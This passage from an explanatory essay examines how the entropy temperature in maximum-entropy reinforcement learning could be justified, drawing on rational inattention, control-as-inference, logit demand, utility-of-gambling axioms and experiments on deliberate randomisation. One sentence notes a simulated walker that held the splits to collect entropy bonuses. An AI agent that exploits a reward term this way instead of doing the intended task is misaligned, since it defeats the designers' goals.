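Unlike α, λ is supposed to be a fact about the decision maker, so it should be measurable. In a task with two equally likely answers, the theory implies that the log odds of answering correctly equal the prize divided by λ. If a person answers correctly 75% of the time for a prize of $10, the log odds are 1.10 and λ is about $9.10 per nat. The theory then predicts 90% accuracy for a prize of $20. If accuracy rises only to 80%, the second measurement gives a λ of about $14.40 per nat, so no single value of λ fits both results.

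Results of this second kind seem to be common. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, report that people in perception experiments often respond less to incentives than mutual information predicts. A more basic problem they describe is that mutual information doesn't depend on how similar two situations are, so telling 49 dots from 51 should be no harder than telling 10 from 90. In practice the first is much harder, so λ would have to differ between the tasks.

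A direct measurement would record the time, money or energy used to acquire information. A robot's designer could, for instance, measure how much battery charge the robot uses to identify an object with a given reliability, and convert that charge into reward. This could give an actual value for λ, but only if the information cost is proportional to mutual information, and many such costs aren't. A camera uses about the same energy per picture however much uncertainty the picture resolves. Bloedel and colleagues note that researchers can rarely observe information costs directly, which also makes assumptions about them hard to test.

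Choices alone can't settle the matter either. Fosgerau and colleagues prove that any standard model in which people's tastes fluctuate at random is equivalent to one with steady tastes and a suitable cost of information. A softmax pattern in someone's choices could therefore come from inattention or changing tastes. Varying the prizes and the available information, as in the dollar example, gives better evidence than watching everyday choices.

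### A unit of reward and a heat bath

One popular derivation appears to give α = 1 without measuring anything. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets the probability that an action is "optimal" to exp(r), then works out which actions are likely given that every step was optimal. If the environment is deterministic, the result is the maximum entropy policy with temperature 1.

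This works only because the definition fixes the unit of reward. If we subtract 1 from the three rewards so that exp(r) can be a probability, the actions count as optimal with probabilities 1, 0.905 and 0.449. If the three actions start out equally likely, the policy's probabilities are then 0.425, 0.384 and 0.191, the same as the softmax at α = 1. If we first write the same rewards in units a tenth as large, we get the policy for α = 0.1. Levine recovers ordinary reward maximisation by letting the rewards grow without limit.

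A designer could fix the unit by using real probabilities of success. Suppose the actions succeed with probabilities 1, 0.905 and 0.449. The derived policy then gives the probability that each action was the one taken, given that the attempt succeeded. Following that policy succeeds 86% of the time, while always taking the first action never fails. So even with a meaningful unit, the policy is a poor recommendation for what to do next, though it is a good guess about someone else's past action.

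*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls the exponential assumption a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" that became popular because it is mathematically convenient. Levine concedes that it may look that way at first, but defends it because it leads to useful algorithms. Both can be right, since a convenient assumption can produce good algorithms without establishing how much randomness is worth.

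Physics has a much better answer to what fixes a temperature. A small system that can exchange energy with a heat bath, such as the air in a room, gets its temperature from the bath. If the system takes energy E, the bath's entropy falls by E/T, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1, so the number of arrangements open to the bath is multiplied by exp(−E/T). All arrangements of the system and bath together are equally likely, so each state of the system with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the bath's temperature.

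A learning agent has no such surroundings. The closest equivalent is probably SAC's averaged entropy target, which makes many states share one temperature, as objects in a room do. But the designer has to choose that target, whereas nobody has to choose how a room's entropy changes with its energy.

### What the derived temperatures have in common

| Argument | What determines the temperature | What happens when the reason lapses |
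|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewards | The largest errors to guard against | Zero once the rewards are certain |
| Hedge | Number of rounds and actions, range of rewards | Falls towards zero as the rounds add up |
| K-learning | Uncertainty about the actions' values | Zero once the values are known |
| Rational inattention | The cost of a nat of information | No randomness if payoffs are known or information is free |
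| Log-probability | The unit of reward | Stays at 1 by definition |
| Heat bath | The surroundings | A learning agent has no equivalent |

In the first four rows, randomness is a means to more reward or a by-product of saving effort. The temperature changes with the threat, the agent's knowledge or the penalty on information, so a designer can't reuse it in a task where these differ. The derivations can also disagree within one task. In the three-action example, guarding against errors of 0.05 requires a temperature above 0.046, while K-learning gives 0.094 after 100 observations of each action and 0.024 after 10,000. A designer who wants to address both concerns would need a new derivation that covers them together.

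These reasons may never lapse completely, because nobody is ever certain of the rewards, so it makes sense to keep some randomness in a deployed robot. But the right amount of randomness would depend on how much doubt remained, and would fall with a better sensor or a more carefully designed reward. Someone who values variety for its own sake has no reason to want less of it because the sensor improved.

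### Simply naming a price

The best reply is that a preference doesn't need a derivation. People can't derive from a theorem how much salt belongs in soup or how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth, but their answers aren't arbitrary. A designer or user could likewise state how much reward a nat of entropy is worth, and that amount would be the right temperature for them.

Suppose a music service plays one of three albums each evening, and a listener values them at $1.00, $0.90 and $0.20 per play. Of several mixtures the service offers, the listener prefers the one that plays the first album 62% of the time, the second 37% and the third 1%, which is the softmax policy at α = 0.2. The listener gives up about 5 cents an evening compared with always hearing the first album and, if entropy is the right measure of variety, values variety at 20 cents per nat at the margin.

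This price avoids the main weakness of the derived temperatures. The listener already knows all three albums, faces no adversary and could find the favourite without effort, so none of the other reasons for an entropy term applies, yet the term stays. Others can also check whether the listener has the price right. For a new set of albums worth $1.00, $0.50 and $0.50, the same 20 cents per nat implies playing the favourite 86% of the time. If the listener wants it only half the time, either the first answer was careless or the taste is not a fixed price on entropy.

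Most designers who set α picked a value that trained well and have not made a statement of this kind. The reply shows that a temperature could be well justified without a theorem, but only by someone who wants the variety and can say what they would give up for it.

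## Could a taste for variety be a price on entropy, and do people have one?

Economists have long had a model of a buyer much like the listener who values variety at 20 cents per nat. They often describe a market as if one imaginary person, the representative consumer, bought everything sold in it. Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1988) showed in *A Representative Consumer Theory of the Logit Model* that if this person's utility contains an entropy term, demand follows the logit model, which is the economists' name for the softmax rule. They interpreted the entropy term as a liking for variety.

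### Shares instead of chances

Let v(i) be the value of a unit of product i minus its price, and let s(i) be the product's share of everything the consumer buys. The consumer chooses the shares to maximise

Σ s(i) v(i) − α Σ s(i) log s(i).

This is the single-choice objective with shares in place of probabilities, so the best shares are proportional to exp(v(i)/α). The listener's three albums, worth $1.00, $0.90 and $0.20 per play, get the same shares as in the mixture the listener preferred earlier.

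The entropy here measures how evenly the consumer divides plays among the albums. It doesn't depend on chance, so the consumer could play them in a fixed rotation. The guard robot that alternates between two wings has no policy entropy, but it would get the maximum score on this measure.

A population in which nobody likes variety can produce exactly the same demand. Suppose each listener plays only their favourite album. A listener's value for album i is the common value v(i) plus a random amount, drawn separately for each listener and album from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale α. The share of listeners whose favourite is album i is then proportional to exp(v(i)/α). At α = 20 cents, the same market shares could therefore come from one consumer who pays 20 cents per nat for variety or from a crowd whose values for each album have a standard deviation of about 26 cents.

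The average listener in the crowd values their favourite at $1.097. Of this, $0.954 is the common value, and the other $0.143 comes from the match with personal taste and is exactly α times the entropy of the market shares. A company that adds this entropy term to its objective may be valuing the freedom of different people to choose different things.

Some patterns of demand do rule out the simplest version of the crowd, in which every buyer picks one product and tastes differ only by added random amounts. In that version, a price cut on one product can only draw buyers away from the others. *The Inverse Product Differentiation Logit Model* (Fosgerau, Monardo and de Palma, 2021) gives the representative consumer separate coefficients for variety among products and variety among groups of products. In this model, two products can be complements, so that a price cut on one raises sales of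 the other.

When they estimated the model on breakfast cereal sales in Chicago, they found that some products were complements. But they also show that the model fits a more general population of varied buyers, each maximising their own utility, so complements don't prove a taste for variety either.

Individual purchase histories would show whether people seek variety better than market totals would, since a person who only ever buys one album is not doing so. A varied history is harder to interpret, because the person's favourite may change from day to day.

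### One rate in every menu

If a person does have a fixed price on entropy, it should not depend on which other options happen to be available. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, work out how to check this from choices alone. They study a person who picks probabilities to maximise

Σ [ u(a) p(a) − c(p(a)) ],

where u is utility and c is a convex function, which makes spreading the probabilities attractive. They call this additive perturbed utility. Entropy is the case c(p) = α p log p, but economists have also used a quadratic function and a logarithmic one.

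In the entropy case, which gives the softmax rule, the log-odds of two options equal their difference in utility divided by α, so adding or removing other options should not change them. The other forms give different predictions. Suppose a listener with two albums plays the favourite 62.5% of the time, and the service then adds a third album that the listener likes exactly as much as the second.

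| Form of c | Favourite's share, two albums | Favourite's share, three albums | Odds of favourite over second album |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 62.5% | 45.5% | stay at 1.67 |
| Quadratic | 62.5% | 50% | rise from 1.67 to 2 |
| Logarithmic | 62.5% | 42% | fall from 1.67 to 1.45 |

If the odds change, the listener may still like variety, but does not put a fixed weight on entropy. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the general model needs only a weaker condition, in which the odds become constant after one fixed rescaling of all the probabilities. Under that condition, a person who chooses one option more often than another in one menu must do so in every menu that contains both. The constant-odds test fails for near-duplicates such as the red and blue buses, so it makes sense only for options that are really distinct.

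Passing the test would not show that the person values variety, since random tastes and inattention also produce softmax choices. Fudenberg and colleagues describe another possibility, that people are unsure of their true utility and vary their choices to hedge.

### Entropy in preferences over lotteries

People's choices from a menu reveal only the mixture they like best, if they chose a mixture at all. We learn more by asking them to rank mixtures, including ones they would never pick. Decision theorists call a mixture a lottery, a list of outcomes with their probabilities. In standard expected utility theory, the value of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, and the randomness itself has no value.

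Economists have discussed an extra "utility of gambling" for more than a century, but few wrote down a theory of it. In 1976, J. R. Meginniss derived one in which the value of a lottery is its expected utility plus a constant times its entropy. Luce, Ng and colleagues (2008), in *Utility of gambling I*, developed the idea with axioms about receiving two gambles at once. Rommeswinkel (2025), in *Procedural Mixture Sets*, objects that the axioms in this line of work make the value of two gambles the sum of their separate values. Under those axioms, a person's attitude to one gamble cannot depend on whether the other is risky.

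The sequel, *Utility of gambling II* (2008), combines an entropy term with a weighted form of utility and fits the Allais paradox. In the paradox, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Taking away an 89% chance of $1 million from both options leaves an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many people then prefer the second. This switch violates expected utility because both options changed in the same way.

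A dislike of entropy is enough to explain the Allais paradox. The risky lottery has 0.38 nats more entropy than the certain million in the first pair, but 0.02 nats less than the alternative in the second. Someone who dislikes entropy therefore has an extra reason to avoid the risky lottery only in the first pair. A liking for entropy would push choices the other way.

Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, start from weaker assumptions. Their two main axioms are:

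- Branch cancellation. Suppose two lotteries give the same prize with the same probability, and that prize appears nowhere else in either. Replacing it in both lotteries with another prize that appears in neither does not change which lottery the person prefers.
- Dominance between lotteries with the same probabilities. If two lotteries have the same list of probabilities, such as 60% and 40%, and one gives a better distribution of prizes, the person prefers it.

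Given some conditions on continuity and on adding a common prize, a person satisfies these axioms if and only if they maximise expected utility minus a term that depends only on the probabilities. The Allais choices do not violate branch cancellation, because the common prize also appears elsewhere in the lotteries.

Entropy is not the only term that fits. A quadratic term and the square root of entropy also do, as does a penalty for each distinct prize if the continuity conditions change. A stronger version of branch cancellation applies when the lotteries share a whole sub-lottery instead of a single prize. It implies that the term is a sum of separate contributions from each probability. Dong and Mononen cite an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which 82% of participants wanted their own choices to satisfy this stronger rule. However, both entropy and the quadratic term satisfy it.

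Rommeswinkel gets much closer to entropy by requiring that a person's ranking of two lotteries stay the same when each becomes part of a larger lottery whose other outcomes appear in neither. If the music service starts playing podcasts on half of all evenings, a listener who values variety by its entropy still wants the same mixture of albums on the remaining evenings. The listener with the quadratic taste in the table would now want the favourite on 75% of those evenings instead of 62.5%, although nothing about the albums has changed.

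This requirement is close to Shannon's rule for splitting a choice into stages, restated as a condition on preferences. The only formulas that satisfy it are expected utility plus entropy and a related family that raises the probabilities to a power. Mononen (2025), in *On Preference for Simplicity and Probability Weighting*, similarly relaxes a standard axiom to allow for the effect of splitting one prize into two, and derives either an entropy cost or power-weighted probabilities.

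The axioms determine the formula but not what the entropy stands for. Rommeswinkel's main application replaces "is at least as good as" with "takes at least as long as", so entropy measures how long people take to decide. This fits the observation that the time people take to press the right button grows with the logarithm of the number of buttons.

### Why the ratio is real

Changing the unit of reward changes α, but not its size relative to differences in utility. By Rommeswinkel's uniqueness theorem, if two formulas of the entropy kind represent the same ranking of lotteries, they can differ only by a positive factor that multiplies both the utilities and the entropy weight, and a constant added to all utilities.

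Doubling the listener's entropy weight without changing the utilities therefore describes a different person, who would rank some mixtures differently. The weight divided by a difference in utility stays the same when the units change. For the difference between this listener's best and worst albums, that ratio is a quarter.

A single question can reveal that ratio. Ask the listener how often the service could play the worst album, with the favourite the rest of the time, before the mixture became no better than the favourite alone. At the limit p, the loss equals the gain from entropy:

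p × (utility gap) = α H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. With a gap of 80 cents and α at 20 cents per nat, p is about 4.9%.

A second question tests whether the price stays the same. For the second-best album, which is only 10 cents worse than the favourite, the same α gives a limit of about 85%. A listener who answers 5% to the first question and 40% to the second may well enjoy variety, but does not have a single price on entropy. The test requires the relative sizes of the two utility gaps. The listener can reveal these by comparing mixtures with the same probabilities, since their entropies are equal and cancel out.

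Rommeswinkel notes that the weight α matters only relative to differences in the value of outcomes, and that without such differences only its sign affects the ranking. If all the albums were equally good, then, no question could reveal the size of α. The theorem also covers only one person's ranking of one set of lotteries, so that person's ratio could differ next year, or for lunches rather than albums.

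### Liking or disliking entropy

A person likes randomness or variety if the weight on entropy is positive and dislikes it if the weight is negative, which economists usually describe as aversion to complexity. In *Complexity and Misspecification*, Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026) use an entropy term to represent a preference for simplicity, and note that the representative consumer behind logit demand also maximises a utility with such a term.

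Someone who puts a positive weight on entropy mixes the available options according to the softmax rule, while someone who puts a negative weight on it never gains by mixing, because a mixture earns no more reward than the best option and has more entropy. Softmax choices therefore cannot come from a dislike of entropy in one's own choices.

An experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger, which Dong and Mononen analyse, suggests that people put a negative weight on entropy in money lotteries. Participants valued a lottery with a 40% chance of $30 and a 60% chance of $20, as well as a version that split the 60% chance of $20 into a 30% chance of $19.50 and a 30% chance of $20.50. Ordinary risk aversion should lower the value by less than one cent, but participants valued the split version $0.47 less on average (standard error $0.11).

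The split adds 0.416 nats of entropy, so the price of entropy would have to be about minus $1.13 per nat to explain the drop. A fixed cost for each distinct prize would explain it equally well. The value then levelled off as the two prizes moved further apart, which fits both explanations, because moving them changes neither the entropy nor the number of prizes. Participants may also have undervalued the longer lottery because it was harder to add up, which would be a mistake rather than a preference.

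Another version of the experiment presented the 60% chance of $20 as two 30% chances of $20. Participants valued it about the same as the original, so they seem to have merged the duplicates. An agent with a plain entropy bonus over a list of actions does not merge duplicates, as in the example with ten names for one action.

The same person may dislike entropy in a money lottery and enjoy it in a playlist. Casinos and public lotteries suggest that many people enjoy some money gambles too. So even the sign of the price seems to depend on what people are choosing.

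### The coin that has already landed

The main objection to an entropy term in preferences is that it breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom requires that if lottery P is at least as good as lottery Q, then a coin toss between P and R is at least as good as a coin toss between Q and R, for any lottery R.

Suppose two albums, A and B, are each worth $1.00 to the listener. If R is album A, the axiom implies that a toss between A and A, which is just A, is as good as a toss between B and A. But at 20 cents per nat, the toss between B and A has an entropy bonus of 13.9 cents, so the listener values it at $1.139.

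This seems to cause a problem once the coin has landed. If it lands on A, the listener is sure to get an album worth $1.00, but a new toss seems worth 13.9 cents more. The listener should be willing to pay up to 13.9 cents for another toss, and to do so again after every toss, without ever hearing any music.

Mark Machina answered this kind of argument in 1989 with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She prefers tossing a coin to giving either child the treat outright. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another because his mother prefers a toss to just giving Abigail the treat. She refuses because he has already had his chance. Machina argued that a person whose preferences violate independence should not evaluate the remaining options as if the earlier risk had never existed.

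The reply works well for entropy if the listener cares about the final probabilities of the albums. Before any toss, a plan to toss twice and accept the second result gives each album a 50% chance, just like a plan to toss once. The listener will want to toss again only if they forget the first toss and evaluate the choice afresh.

To carry out the plan, the listener must still turn down a toss that would look attractive to someone facing the same two albums for the first time. Critics regard that as acting against one's present preferences. One answer is that the preference depends on the past. This is unsurprising for a taste for variety, since someone who heard album A yesterday often has a reason to want B today.

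Machina's reply does not help if each toss has a value of its own. Rommeswinkel's first theorem allows a toss between two identical outcomes to be better than the outcome itself, so adding tosses keeps raising the plan's value, even when it is judged before the first toss. The many-step objective in reinforcement learning also adds a new entropy bonus for every choice. Suppose an agent can play album A, play album B or choose again, where playing either album earns 1.0 and ends the process, and choosing again earns nothing. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the best policy chooses again 92% of the time, an average of nearly 12 times before playing an album. The simulated walker that held the splits to collect entropy bonuses had a similar incentive.

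A second objection concerns stochastic dominance, the rule that making an outcome better should never make a lottery worse. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, argue that any utility of gambling almost unavoidably violates either this rule or transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. Their model has a jump in value between certainty and risk instead of an entropy term.

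They give the example of people in casinos who bet the same stake on odd and on even in roulette. The bets cancel out unless the ball lands on zero, when the player loses both. The player can never come out ahead, but the bet still makes sense if the pleasure of playing is worth more than the small expected loss.

A price on entropy gives the same kind of result. At 20 cents per nat, a coin toss between 99 cents and 98 cents is worth about $1.12, more than a certain dollar. This seems plainly irrational for money. It is less damaging for albums, because a taste for variety involves sometimes playing an album one likes a little less. The objection is therefore strongest when the value assigned to each outcome already covers everything the person cares about.

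Redefining the outcomes so that "album A after a toss" differs from "album A for certain" might rescue expected utility, but without further limits this can explain any choice at all. Diecidue and colleagues make the same point about an unrestricted cost of gambling, which could fit even intransitive choices. A fixed price on entropy is more informative because one number has to fit every mixture, so the answers to a few questions can refute it.

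### Do people randomise on purpose?

Experiments can show whether people have a preference for entropy and whether it is stable, but not whether it is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same distinction for expected utility, which predicts many real choices badly but may still be the right standard of rationality.

People often choose differently when they face the same question twice. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tested in 2017 whether this is deliberate. In the main part of the experiment, 80 participants chose one lottery from each of ten pairs. Each pair appeared three times, with other questions in between, and a fourth time with the option of paying for a coin toss to decide. In another part, participants answered the same question several times in a row, knowing that it would repeat.

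In both parts, a large majority of participants gave different answers to the same question. This is more striking when the repeated questions came in a row, because participants could easily have repeated their previous answer. If the experimenter pays out one of three answers at random, someone who chooses the first lottery twice and the second once has a 2/3 chance of getting the first and a 1/3 chance of getting the second. Some participants also paid for the coin toss.

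Agranov and Ortoleva argued that differences in expected utility explained little of the variation in people's answers. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues disagreed in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025), after reanalysing the data from the repetitions that were far apart. The original experiment had "hard" pairs, with almost equally good lotteries, and "easy" pairs, with one much better lottery, but nothing in between. The original analysis included labels for hard and easy pairs, which absorbed almost all of the effect of the utility differences.

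The researchers then ran three new experiments. In the first, each participant saw 57 pairs of lotteries. The researchers used 20 pairs to estimate each participant's utility function and the other 37 to test it. Most of the 37 had intermediate utility differences, and participants were less consistent the closer two lotteries were in value. When the researchers looked only at the seven pairs taken from the earlier study, the labels again accounted for the effect of the utility differences.

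Participants could also choose a free random mixture of two lotteries. If people answered inconsistently to create a mixture they preferred, those who asked for a particular mixture should have chosen the two lotteries in the same proportions when the question was repeated. The design made an exact match possible, but the proportions differed significantly. People's inconsistency is therefore poor evidence of the mixtures they want, and a temperature fitted to their everyday choices probably measures something else as well.

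The second experiment offered a free coin toss for the same 37 pairs and for 37 copies with every amount of money halved. Participants tossed the coin more often for the copies, as a fixed price on entropy predicts. A fair toss gives up half the gap between two options on average and adds 0.693 nats, so it is worthwhile when the gap is less than 1.39α. At α = 20 cents, the limit is about 28 cents, and halving the amounts brings more pairs below it. If the price were proportional to the stakes, halving the amounts would not have changed how often participants tossed the coin.

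But people with no taste for randomness might do the same, because which option they get matters less when the two are close in value. The third experiment therefore charged for some of the tosses. Someone who values entropy should pay a little for a toss, while someone who is indifferent between the options should pay nothing. Participants took a costly toss only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 never took one.

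Someone who won't pay 10 cents to toss a coin between two equally good lotteries values entropy at less than about 14 cents per nat. Some pairs in the experiment were easy choices, so even a person who liked entropy might have refused the toss. Still, a strong general liking for randomness would have led to many more paid tosses. About a quarter of the participants paid at least once, so a minority may have such a liking, though some of those payments may have been mistakes.

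Alós-Ferrer and colleagues do not deny that some people deliberately randomise when they have the option. Their reanalysis of the earlier study does not explain why people varied their answers when asked the same question several times in a row. They may have been hedging between two uncertain preferences, which would not count as a taste for variety.

These experiments also have limited relevance to the representative consumer. A person who wants varied music can get it from a fixed rotation, and has no particular reason to toss a coin between two money lotteries. So the evidence that few people value randomness is not evidence that few people value spreading their consumption more evenly.

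### Does the rate carry over between tasks?

Marina Agranov, Paul Healy and Kirby Nielsen studied whether the same people randomise in different settings. Participants made each decision 20 times at once, both in games against other people and in individual choices, and could randomise by varying their answers. People who randomised in one setting tended to do so in the others. A sizeable share randomised in every setting, even when one option was clearly better.

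This is the best evidence here that liking to mix is a lasting trait. But someone can mix consistently without putting a constant price on entropy. Suppose a participant earns $1 for correctly guessing a colour and guesses each colour as often as it comes up, a habit psychologists call probability matching. If red comes up 60% of the time, guessing red on 12 of 20 repetitions fits the softmax rule with α at 49 cents per nat. If red comes up 90% of the time, guessing red on 18 of 20 fits an α of 36 cents. The participant's habit is the same in both cases, but the fitted price falls by more than 25%.

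Psychologists also fit reinforcement learning models to people's choices, usually with a softmax rule, so they have many estimates of human temperatures. Maria Eckstein and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 complete three learning tasks in one session, and fitted a model to each task. Estimates of exploration and decision noise in one task helped predict those in the others, and changed with age in similar ways across tasks. The researchers found no evidence that learning rates carried over between tasks. Even the estimates of decision noise agreed significantly less across tasks than the method's precision would have allowed.

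Such a correlation is not enough to show that people have a stable exchange rate. If everyone's temperature were twice as high in one task as in another, the correlation would be perfect even though nobody had the same rate in both. The fitted temperature also reflects whatever the model leaves out, such as lapses of attention or a strategy the researchers did not consider. In a learning task, it may include useful exploration.

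A more direct test would measure how much money someone would pay for variety among albums, then use that price to predict how they divide their lunches among restaurants they already know well. A match would be hard to explain as noise, because no learning would be involved and the price would be in the same unit for both choices. None of these studies included such a test.
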